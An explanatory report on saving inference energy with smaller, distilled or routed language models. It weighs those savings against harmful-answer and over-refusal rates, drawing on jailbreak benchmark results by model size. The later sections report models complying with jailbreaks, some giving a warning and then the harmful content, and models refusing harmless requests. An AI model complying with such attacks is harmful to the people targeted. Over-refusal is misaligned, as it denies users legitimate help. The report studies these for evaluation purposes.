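# Cutting the cost and energy of AI inference with smaller or routed models, and what it does to harmful output

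## The decision and the quantities it depends on

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies use these models for chat assistants, search, coding tools and customer service, and every reply uses electricity in a data centre. The largest models generally give the best answers and use the most energy per answer. An operator (the company or institution that offers a model to users) can therefore save money and energy by using a cheaper system for some or all of the work. Cheaper systems may also respond differently to requests for content the operator does not want to supply, such as instructions for a weapon or a false accusation against a named person.

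An operator that now answers every request with one large model could switch to a cheaper system that handles ordinary work about as well. Whether it should depends on how much energy the switch would save, how many harmful answers each system gives, how many harmless requests each refuses, and what users ask. Researchers measure all of these, but under overlapping names, so readers can easily mistake one quantity for another.

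### What a request costs

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The unit of work is the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word or part of one. The model reads the prompt and writes its answer in tokens, and providers usually bill by the token. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it reads a stored record of everything earlier in the exchange. Tokens late in a long exchange use more energy than early ones, though the bill does not distinguish between them.

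A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the values that training adjusts. There are usually billions of them. Larger models require more arithmetic, which *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) approximates as about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. They also require more memory traffic, because the chip must fetch the weights again at every decode step. *SweetSpot* (2026) starts from the premise that, on modern chips, moving this data increasingly uses more energy than the arithmetic does.

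Operators soften the cost by batching, which means serving several requests at once so that they share each fetch of the weights. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, express the data that the chip must read for each output token as a sum:

data per token = W / B + K × L

For each token it generates, the chip reads about W/B + K × L bytes, where W is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the number of requests in the batch, K is the number of bytes stored for each earlier token, and L is the number of earlier tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has 140 gigabytes of weights. With one user, the chip reads all 140 gigabytes for every token. With 32 users in the batch, each token's share falls to about 4.4 gigabytes. For a model a tenth of the size, both figures are a tenth as large. Each request has its own K × L term, which batching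 doesn't reduce and which grows as the conversation gets longer.

For a fixed length of prompt and answer, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) models energy per request as rising roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the number of these active parameters is a better guide to their computation than the total. Answer length also varies between models. If a small model uses a fifth of the energy per token but writes six times as many tokens, it uses more energy than the large one. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues warn that a model with a lower listed price per token can likewise have a higher total cost. The quantity to compare is therefore energy per request on stated equipment, in joules or watt-hours (1 Wh is 3,600 J).

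An operator can cut that figure in three main ways. The simplest is to serve everyone with a smaller model. Another is to make a cheaper version of its existing model, through distillation or quantization. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In quantization, they store the model's numbers at lower precision. Quantization shrinks W but not the parameter count, so an operator can't work out a model's cost from the parameter count alone.

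The remaining way is to keep both models and divide the work. A router chooses a model for each request before either answers. A cascade lets the small model answer first and passes the request to the large one if the answer fails a check, in which case the operator pays for both answers. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good answer to an ordinary request is correct and useful, while a good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. A router or check trained to predict only usefulness is therefore not trained to handle harmful requests correctly.

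"Large model" and "small model" will mean the more and the less expensive of the models under comparison. Neither term implies anything about safety.

### Harmful answers, refusals and the judge

A harmful request is one that the system should not fulfil under the operator's policy. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, count both partial and full refusals of safe prompts as over-refusal, which can raise the measured rate considerably when a model gives more partial refusals than full ones.

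The two error rates should be considered together, because a model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) write in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe."

Somebody has to decide which answers count as harmful. That is the judge, which may be a person but is more often another language model, with people checking a sample of its labels. A judge makes mistakes, and the mistakes do not simply cancel when an operator compares two systems. Suppose the large model really complies with 5% of harmful requests and the small one with 20%. A judge that misses one harmful answer in ten and wrongly flags one harmless answer in twenty will report 9.25% and 22%. The true ratio is four to one, and the reported ratio is about 2.4 to one. (These figures are invented, but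 the direction is general: false alarms make a safer system look closer to a less safe one.)

Attack success rate is the compliance rate on jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals. It is measured in several ways. Maple and colleagues divide the number of harmful answers by the number evaluated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes another common version, which gives the attacker several attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if any attempt works. This version gives the fraction of requests that succeed, which rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, ninety attempts give about 60%, although the model is no more likely to comply on any single attempt.

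Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at an answer, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. Two attack success rates are comparable only when they use the same definition, judge and number of attempts.

### From a test set to real traffic

None of these rates tells an operator how many harmful answers its users will receive. For that it needs the harmful output rate, the share of all answers in a given stream of requests that are harmful. It depends on the requests as much as on the model:

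harmful output rate = h × c + (1 − h) × u

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the compliance rate, and u the rate at which harmless requests draw harmful answers.

The example used from here on has invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An operator receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The large model uses 20 units of energy per request and complies with 5% of harmful requests. The small model uses 1 unit and complies with 20%. Each request gets one answer, harmless requests never get harmful answers (u = 0), and users send the same requests in the same numbers after the switch.

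| | Large model for everything | Small model for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used (units) | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful output rate | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The switch saves 95% of the energy and adds 150 harmful answers. On a test set of only harmful requests, the small model would give harmful answers 20% of the time, a hundred times its rate in this traffic. In a service where one request in ten is harmful, its rate would be 2%.

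Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a conversion of this kind for each category of harm, multiplying the share of test requests that a model does not refuse by the category's prevalence in real use. Their version treats every non-refusal as a harmful answer and leaves out u, the share of harmless requests that get a harmful answer. This may be reasonable for a test of deliberate misuse, but it could miss most of a general assistant's harmful answers, since an ordinary health question can draw dangerous advice. The running example has 99,000 harmless requests, so a u of one in a thousand would add 99 harmful answers, about twice as many as the large model gives to all the harmful requests.

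The conversion also assumes that the harmful requests in the test resemble the ones users send. Test designers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the result "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs" and instead track how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs in actual conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, however, that a set of hostile prompts could be far from ordinary use and still close to what real attackers write. Such a set can find weaknesses that a sample of ordinary traffic would almost never touch, but it cannot supply h.

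Even with the right mix of topics, the operator has to use the requests it has tested to judge the risk from requests nobody has sent yet. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) separates estimating the probability of a harmful answer to a given request from the later step of inferring the risk over new requests.

Over-refusal rates need the same conversion into counts. In the running example, each percentage point of compliance means 10 harmful answers, while each percentage point of over-refusal means 990 refused users. A change that looks small on a test of harmless requests can therefore be the one users notice most.

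### How often and how severe

The table gives all harmful answers equal weight. Maple and colleagues define a hazard as a category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm, and risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harmful outcome and its severity. A cheaper model may increase the likelihood because its weaker refusals let it comply more often, but reduce the severity because it has less knowledge to draw on. Yu and colleagues make this point by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model that cannot produce some of the dangerous material GPT-5 is capable of producing.

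Suppose a harmful answer from the large model does five times as much damage as one from the small model. The large model's 50 harmful answers then do 250 units of damage and the small model's 200 do 200 units, so switching to the small model reduces total harm even though it quadruples the number of harmful answers. If a harmful answer from the large model does less than four times as much damage, switching increases both.

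The argument works best where the danger lies in instructions, because bad instructions fail. It works less well for hate speech, defamation or sexual content, where the text itself is the harm and a weak model can often write it well enough. The severity weights are also hard to defend. Yu and colleagues object that severity scales often leave unclear whether each step up represents the same amount of harm, and multiplying a count by such a number gives a result that looks more exact than it is.

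Recording more detail about each answer helps more than applying a single weight. Maple and colleagues score answers on enablement, which is how far the answer increases the user's ability to do the harmful thing. An answer scores 0 for no help, 1 for background or common knowledge, and 2 for specific, usable assistance. A separate score from 0 to 2, legitimization, records whether the answer treats the behaviour as acceptable. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. A small model that treats the behaviour as acceptable but gets everything wrong can therefore count as a violation, just as a model that gives working instructions does. The enablement scores distinguish these cases, which the overall violation rate combines.

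### What "without raising harmful output" could mean

An operator that promises to save energy without raising harmful output has promised one of several things.

The strictest standard for the total allows no increase, so in the running example the cheaper system may give at most 50 harmful answers. This is a clear goal but an awkward test, because counts vary by chance. If the large model answered another 1,000 harmful requests of the same kind, its total would typically differ from 50 by about seven. An operator that saw 54 harmful answers from the cheaper system could not tell from that count alone whether anything had changed.

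A second reading allows an increase up to a stated margin. A margin of 10 extra harmful answers per 100,000 requests would permit 60, which here means a compliance rate of 6%. An operator can also set the margin as a ratio. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the MLCommons safety benchmark on which the jailbreak test builds, grades systems against a reference system. In the bands that Maple and colleagues set out, "Good" extends up to one and a half times the reference's rate of violations. With the large model as the reference, that would allow just under 75 harmful answers, and the small model, at four times the reference's rate, would receive the lowest grade, "Poor". The bands exist to grade products, so an operator that borrowed them would still have to judge how much extra harm a given saving is worth. It has to choose the margin, and a test large enough to detect a breach,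 before it sees the results.

Under the third reading, no category of harm may increase. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests concern fraud and 100 concern weapons, and the large model complies with 5% of each, giving 45 and 5 harmful answers. A cheaper system that complies with 4% of the fraud requests and 10% of the weapons requests gives 36 and 10. Its total is 46, down from 50, so it passes the first reading, but it gives twice as many answers that help with weapons. Ghosh and colleagues report a grade for each hazard as well as an overall one, partly because different uses of a model carry different hazards. Judging by category prevents a drop in fraud answers from offsetting a rise in weapons answers, but the samples are much smaller. In this example, an operator would be deciding about weapons by comparing five answers with ten.

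## Measuring the compute and energy saved

In the running example, the large model uses 20 units of energy per request and the small model uses 1. On real equipment the gap is often much narrower. For example, one open model almost six times the size of another uses about four times as much energy per request on the same busy server. A small model on a nearly idle server can even use more energy per request than a large model on a full one. An operator therefore has to measure the saving on its own machines and traffic.

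### Where the electricity goes

When a request arrives, an ordinary processor (CPU) turns the text into tokens and schedules the work. The heavy arithmetic runs on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The GPU is busy and draws a lot of power during prefill, when the model processes the prompt. During decode, when the model generates the response, the GPU spends much of the time waiting, partly for data from memory.

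In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured both phases on an Nvidia H200 GPU running Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. When the model read four prompts of 2,048 tokens at once and wrote one token for each, the GPU was active 98% of the time and drew about 559 watts. When the model wrote 128 tokens for each prompt, the GPU was active 57% of the time and average power fell to 273 watts. Longer answers still used more total energy, because writing takes much longer than reading. For a batch of 16 such prompts, the GPU used 1,028 joules for one-token answers and 11,455 joules for 512-token answers.

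Batching saves the most energy when prompts are short. With 512-token prompts and ten-token answers, serving 16 requests together cut a 1-billion-parameter model's energy per output token by a factor of 6.3. With 4,096-token prompts the factor was only 1.17, because the GPU must still process each prompt separately.

Long contexts are now common in coding assistants. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that an 8B model would use 1,788 joules on the median GitHub Copilot request, which has 68,000 tokens of context and produces 247 tokens. If the server has kept its results for the 63,000 tokens it had already processed, the request would use 669 joules. That is still 4.8 times the energy of a request with only the 5,000 new tokens, because the model still rereads the whole context during decode.

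Servers also draw power while idle, and operators keep spare ones running for busy periods and breakdowns. The building needs more electricity for cooling and power conversion. Engineers express this building overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.2 means the overhead adds 20% to the electricity the computers use.

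### A formula and a worked example

These parts combine into a simple estimate:

energy per request = (input tokens × energy per input token + output tokens × energy per output token) × PUE

Each energy-per-token figure is an average for one model on one type of server under one type of load. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) reproduces speed benchmarks that can be used to estimate these figures. With 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs produced 3,662 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B and 14,630 with the 70B version. With 5,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, it produced 579 and 2,400 tokens per second, respectively.

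If the server draws 7.14 kilowatts throughout, which is 70% of its maximum and the paper's central case, a 2,000-token answer generated at 3,662 tokens per second takes 0.55 seconds of server time and about 3,900 joules. That energy covers 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The other request length gives a second equation, and solving the two together gives the energy per input token and per output token. The table applies these values to a request with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, at a PUE of 1.2.

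| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per input token | 0.26 J | 1.06 J |
| Energy per output token | 0.42 J | 1.68 J |
| Server energy for the request | 256 J | 1,034 J |
| Energy with overhead | 307 J (0.085 Wh) | 1,241 J (0.34 Wh) |

The smaller model saves 75%, less than the 83% expected from the parameter counts. The estimate is rough, and for 20,000-token prompts it is about a third too low because energy per token rises with length. Software also affects energy use. In another benchmark in the same paper, the 405B model generates only 2,050 tokens per second on the same kind of server with the same request lengths, which would raise its energy use by nearly 80%.

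### Estimates for large services

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, who published the final version in *Joule* in 2026, use the same inputs but let them vary. For each of 10,000 simulated queries, they draw an answer length, a power level and a PUE at random, and read the server's speed off a curve fitted to the benchmarks. They assume a 500-token prompt and fully loaded servers. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median is 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results lies between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

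That figure is for answers with a median length of 300 tokens. Models that reason at length before answering write far more. When the median length rises to 5,000 tokens, median energy rises to 3.91 Wh, with the middle half of values between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. The simulation probably underestimates energy for the longest answers, because it holds speed constant beyond the benchmarked lengths, while real servers slow down.

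Some well-known public figures are 4 to 20 times higher than these estimates, which Oviedo and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in batching and serving software. They estimate 0.09 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, while AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that runs one request at a time, measured about 1.01 Wh (after an adjustment for numerical precision). For Mixtral 8x22B, another open model, they estimate 0.06 Wh, while the International Energy Agency estimates about 1.25 Wh. The lower figures are more realistic for a service with millions of users, but a hospital or small firm that runs its own server for a few dozen people may be closer to the higher ones.

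Nearly all the measurements from efficient deployments fall within the simulation's middle range for the model concerned, but that range is wide, mostly because answer lengths vary, so the agreement is looser than it first appears. For Llama 3.1 405B, two separate measurements gave 0.21 Wh, while the simulated median is 0.39 Wh. Part of the gap arises because most of the measurements include only the GPUs, while the simulation includes the whole server and the cooling.

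Google reports in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, measured on machines in service. The accelerators used 0.14 Wh, the CPUs and their memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and data-centre overhead 0.02. The total includes the supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts, but excludes training, users' own devices and the network outside the data centre.

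Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they used a narrower boundary, counting only the accelerators and only the most efficient tenth of data centres. Many benchmarks use a similar method. An operator that compared a small model's GPU energy with a large model's full energy could therefore report a saving of more than half even if it had saved no energy.

Elsworth and colleagues also use "median" in an unusual way. They average the energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and take the model that served the middle prompt. The 0.24 Wh figure is that model's average, so it doesn't show how much energy the longest prompts use. They also don't give the length of a typical prompt or answer, which makes the figure hard to use as a baseline for another service.

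The median energy per query is not a safe basis for estimating total energy use. Using a simulation, Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice the simulation's median. Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. The rest comes from long answers, which raise the mean far more than the median. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the total rises to 1.7 GWh.

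Figures like these also go out of date quickly. Google reports that energy for its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, and attributes a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of its machines. An operator that compares a new small model with last year's measurement of its large one may credit the switch with savings that newer software would have brought anyway.

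### Predicting energy from model size

Parameter count can give an operator the right order of magnitude for the energy saved before it installs either model, but it predicts the percentage saved poorly. In measurements that *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses for comparison, with 500 tokens in and 500 out, an 8B model used 0.0093 Wh of GPU energy. A 70B model, with about nine times the parameters, used 0.179 Wh, or 19 times as much. In the worked example above, a model with almost six times the parameters used only four times the energy.

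The formula in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* comes within 5% of the measured energy at 70 billion parameters, but is off by 23% to 27% at 8, 24 and 72 billion. Its coefficients were tuned to measurements from the same outside study, so this isn't an independent test. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues refitted the formula to 13 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and found an average error of about 38%.

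Their own formula, the SIMPLE law, uses a model's internal dimensions instead of its parameter count:

energy = a·n·d²·x + b·n·d·r·(x·y + y²/2) + (c + e·n·d)·y

Here x is the number of input tokens, y is the number of output tokens, n is the number of layers in the model, and d is its width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. r is the amount of context the model stores relative to the standard design, and a, b, c and e are constants that the researchers fitted once for all 13 models. The terms cover reading the prompt, rereading the stored context, and the basic work of generating each new token. The average error is 12%, or 13% for a model left out of the fitting.

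The storage term explains why models of similar size can differ so much in energy efficiency. Averaged over many request lengths, Qwen 2 1.5B (r = 1/6) generated 49 tokens per joule, while OPT 1.3B (r = 1), an older and slightly smaller model, generated 21. The formula applies to one H100 GPU with a fixed batching setup, and Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues did not test it on mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few groups of their weights for each token.

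For mixture-of-experts models, the number of active parameters predicts energy use well only when the hardware is busy. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with an ordinary 1B model. Serving one request at a time, OLMoE used 22.5 joules per output token and the ordinary model used 2.4. With 16 requests at a time and longer prompts, OLMoE used 3.4 joules and the ordinary model 2.2. Another mixture-of-experts model, with 2.7 billion active parameters, went from using 2.5 times as much energy as an ordinary 3B model to using about 10% less.

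These tests ran on standard research software, which handles each group of weights as a separate small job. A production server would probably narrow the gap, and it would also lower all the figures. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 0.55 joules per output token for Llama 3.1 8B with 16 users, 512-token prompts and 128-token answers. For the same prompt and answer lengths, the SIMPLE formula gives about 0.12 joules on optimised software with much larger batches.

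### Why price is a poor substitute

An operator that rents a model through an online interface knows the price but not the energy used, and a 75% lower price may not mean a 75% energy saving. Later tokens in an answer use more energy, but under flat pricing they cost the same as earlier ones. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.55 joules per token for 128-token answers and 2.36 for 8,192-token answers. At a flat price per token, the longer answer's output costs 64 times as much as the shorter one's but uses about 275 times the energy.

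Energy per token can also mislead, because it can fall while total energy rises. When the same researchers lengthened a 1B model's answers from 10 to 512 tokens with 4,096-token prompts, the energy used to read the prompt was spread over more output tokens. Energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, but energy for the whole batch rose fivefold.

Prices also have to cover chips, staff and profit, and a provider can lower its prices without changing anything in the data centre. Listed prices don't even reliably predict the total bill. In a study that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite, the model with the lower listed price cost up to 28 times as much in total as the one with the higher price.

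### How a saving disappears

A small model may need more words to reach the same quality as a larger one. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined their formula with published scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 1.7B model that wrote about 11,900 tokens per problem solved 46% of them at an estimated 2,264 joules each. An 8B model that wrote about 8,100 tokens solved 44% at 1,363 joules. The smaller model used 66% more energy for nearly the same score. The exact ratio is uncertain because the energy figures are calculated, and the answers are well beyond the 4,096 tokens on which the researchers fitted the formula. In the worked example, the 70B model would keep its advantage until it wrote about 2,150 tokens, seven times as many as the 405B model.

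Failed answers also use energy. Suppose the small model uses a quarter of the large model's energy, and 30% of its answers are bad enough that the user asks the large model instead. The average task then uses 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 of the original energy, so the saving is 45% rather than 75%. The true saving is likely to be smaller still, because the second prompt often contains the first exchange and so takes more energy to process. Energy per completed task includes the energy used by retries, which energy per request hides by counting each retry as a separate request.

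Underused hardware can reduce the energy savings more than either of these factors. Oviedo and colleagues put an eight-GPU server's power draw at 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at full load, rising linearly in between. On those figures, a server at half load uses 24% more energy per request than a full one, and a server at a tenth of full load uses about three times as much. At roughly 7% load, the 70B model in the worked example uses as much energy per request as the 405B model on a full server. Measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues suggest that low load increases energy use even more. A 1B model serving one user needed more than 2 joules per output token, about four times as much as the 8B model serving 16 users.

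The saving also depends on what happens to the servers that lose traffic. An operator that moves 80% of its traffic from fully loaded large-model servers to well-filled small-model servers, again at a quarter of the energy per request, would expect to save 60% of its energy. But if it leaves all the large-model servers switched on, they still draw 39% of their former power for a fifth of the work, and the saving is only 41%. To get the rest, the operator must turn servers off or give them other work.

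Keeping two models loaded also means keeping spare capacity for both. One idle eight-GPU server uses about 78 kWh a day at a PUE of 1.2. In the worked example, the operator would have to move about 300,000 requests a day to the smaller model to offset that energy use. A large chat service could easily do this, but many company assistants could not.

If answers become cheaper, people may ask for more of them, or the operator may allow longer ones. Oviedo and colleagues call this the rebound effect. Total energy use can rise even as energy per request falls, so an operator that has promised to cut total consumption needs to report both figures.

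### What to log

Elsworth and colleagues use the most reliable method. They add up the electricity used by every machine assigned to the service over a day or longer, including idle time, multiply it by the site's PUE, and divide by the number of prompts in the same period. A whole week is better where weekends are quiet. Analysts can calculate the saving from the total and use the request records to find out what caused it.

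| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, version and numerical precision for each attempt | Shows which system produced the answer |
| Input tokens, with reused ones counted separately | Reused tokens skip prefill, but the chip still rereads them |
| Output tokens, including reasoning the user never sees | Usually the largest part of the energy |
| Retries and requests passed to another model | Allows a figure per completed task |
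| Number of requests in progress on the server | Reveals half-empty hardware |
| Electricity at each server's power supply, hour by hour | Captures CPUs and idle time, which GPU readings miss |
| The site's PUE | Adds cooling and power conversion |

The total should include the machines that run routers and safety checks, since they use electricity too. The operator should run the old and new systems on the same kind of hardware, in the same weeks and with similar requests, and compare means as well as medians. If it adds the judge's labels for harmful answers and needless refusals to the same request records, it can check whether these failures are concentrated in the requests that save the most energy.

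A customer that rents its models can't meter the servers, but it can log tokens, retries and completed tasks. It can also ask the provider for the energy used per request, what that figure covers, and the servers' typical load. Without those answers, it can report how many tokens it moved to a smaller model, but any energy saving it claims is an estimate.

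## Choosing a smaller model: harmful answers and refusals by size

The simplest way to save energy is to serve every request with a smaller model. The effect on the number of harmful answers depends more on how the developer trained the model than on its size. Very small open models often comply with harmful requests, especially disguised ones. But some small commercial models avoid harmful answers as well as larger ones from the same developer, and two models of the same size can differ by more than a factor of two in how often they give harmful answers.

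### Twelve models on the same requests

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared twelve models. The open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests about cybercrime, fraud, harassment, misinformation and subjects close to chemical and biological weapons, then the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts. A classifier judged the answers, and one person re-checked a tenth of them. The table gives compliance rates for ten of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

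| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Judge's agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 11.8% (9.0–15.3) | 70.8% (66.2–75.0) | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 8.8% (6.4–12.0) | 51.2% (46.3–56.1) | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 1.8% (0.9–3.6) | 12.6% (9.7–16.2) | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 16.0% (12.7–19.9) | 65.6% (60.8–70.1) | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 10.6% (7.9–14.0) | 53.8% (48.9–58.6) | 0.80 |
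| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 3.4% (2.0–5.7) | 17.4% (14.0–21.4) | 0.88 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% (3.1–7.4) | 25.4% (21.4–29.9) | 0.85 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 6.0% (4.1–8.8) | 41.0% (36.3–45.9) | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 2.0% (1.0–3.9) | 13.4% (10.4–17.1) | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8% (0.9–3.6) | 9.4% (6.9–12.7) | 0.91 |

In the Llama family and in Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, larger models comply with jailbreaks far less often than smaller ones. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the running example are plain and 100 are jailbreaks of this kind. At Pal's rates, Qwen2.5-72B would give about 29 harmful answers and Qwen2.5-7B about 130.

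The jailbreak prompts multiplied every model's odds of complying (compliant answers divided by all others) by 6 to 18. The models ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as on jailbreaks, but they complied with plain requests far less often. Because all the requests were harmful, the results can't show whether the larger models also refuse more harmless requests.

The last column of the table is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa falls as attack success rises (a correlation of −0.96), so the judge is least reliable on the models that appear least safe. This is partly because very small models write muddled answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B neither clearly refused nor clearly complied in 31% of its replies to jailbreaks.

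To check how much this could matter, Pal subtracted each model's share of unclear replies from its attack success rate, as if the judge had wrongly counted every unclear reply as harmful. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

Judge errors could also make the gap look smaller than it is. On plain requests, Qwen2.5-7B's measured compliance rate was about five times that of Qwen2.5-72B. Pal assumes, for illustration, that the judge caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. The true rates would then be about 8.8% and 0.9%, a ratio of nearly ten to one.

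Some of the apparent effect of size could come from other differences between the models. Pal ran every open model below 8 billion parameters locally at 4-bit precision and the larger ones through commercial services, which may add their own filters, and ran no model both ways. The models also used different settings for choosing each word, and the two small Llama models belong to a later generation than the 70B one.

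Two models also don't fit the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, has less than half the attack success rate of Llama-3.2-3B, which is close to it in size. Mixtral is far weaker against jailbreaks than the 70B models. Older safety training is at least as likely a cause as Mixtral's design, which uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token. Mixtral is the oldest model in the group, and DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar design, complied with only 12.0% of jailbreaks.

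### Size or safety training

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, all with 5 billion parameters or fewer. It put 70 harmful questions to each model in twelve ways, including asking directly. When asked directly, 22 models complied with more than half of the questions. Averaged over all twelve methods, 36 models complied more than 40% of the time.

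Across these models, size was almost unrelated to the average compliance rate (rank correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Comparing closely related models, including two larger ones that Wang and colleagues tested as a baseline, is more informative.

| Models compared | Direct requests | Average of twelve methods |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2: 1.6B chat / 12B chat | 75.7% / 18.6% | 68.0% / 51.4% |
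| Qwen3: 0.6B / 14B | 35.7% / 20.0% | 45.2% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B / Qwen3 0.6B | 12.9% / 35.7% | 40.5% / 45.2% |
| MiniCPM 2B: without / with preference training | 18.6% / 45.7% | 41.7% / 60.5% |

The two MiniCPM models are the same size, and the developers trained both on example answers. They then trained one further on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization. The version with the extra training complied with more than twice as many direct requests. In most of the study's comparisons of this kind, the extra training made the model less resistant. Good preference data could presumably strengthen refusals, so the result is a reason to test each version of a model rather than to avoid the method.

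The two smallest Qwen models in the table show that a newer generation isn't always safer. Qwen3 0.6B is slightly larger than its predecessor but complied with nearly three times as many direct requests. The difference was 16 questions out of 70, though a gap of only a few points would mean little in a test this small.

Larger models were clearly better at refusing harmful requests when asked directly, but much of that advantage disappeared under the more elaborate attacks. With two of the twelve methods, larger models within the group of 59 were more likely to comply. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to understand a complicated prompt to be misled by it. Some of the weakest models resisted elaborate attacks only because they couldn't follow what the attacker wanted.

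In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about attacks. They tested 13 models below 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion. Size made only a slight difference on direct harmful requests, and the small Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen models generally complied about 10% of the time or less. The larger models had a clearer advantage under jailbreaks. The two teams used different attacks and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

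The same differences in method affect how individual models rank, so a single test is a weak basis for choosing between them. In Pal's test, Phi-3.5-mini complied with 4.8% of plain requests and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 16.8%. In Wang and colleagues' test, Phi-3.5-mini did worse, at 20.0% against 11.4%, though the two models' averages across all twelve methods were almost equal.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's larger Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers more often than the smaller ones: 6.2% of cases at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, so a simple check for cautious wording would miss these failures.

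Larger models within a family probably understand harmful requests better, which makes them easier to mislead, but they may also have received more or better safety training. Which effect is stronger depends on the developer and the sizes compared. Most of the fall in Pal's Qwen results comes between 7 and 72 billion parameters, far above the range of Wang and colleagues' 59 models, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. However, Pal notes that an earlier benchmark, HarmBench, found no link between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

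Needless refusals also seem to depend mainly on training. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on harmful requests paired with safe replies. Some replies included an explicit refusal, while others gave only the reason for not helping. Training on explicit refusals increased needless refusals in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and in models of 70 to 72 billion. Training on reasons alone led to the fewest needless refusals at both scales, with similar safety on harmful requests.

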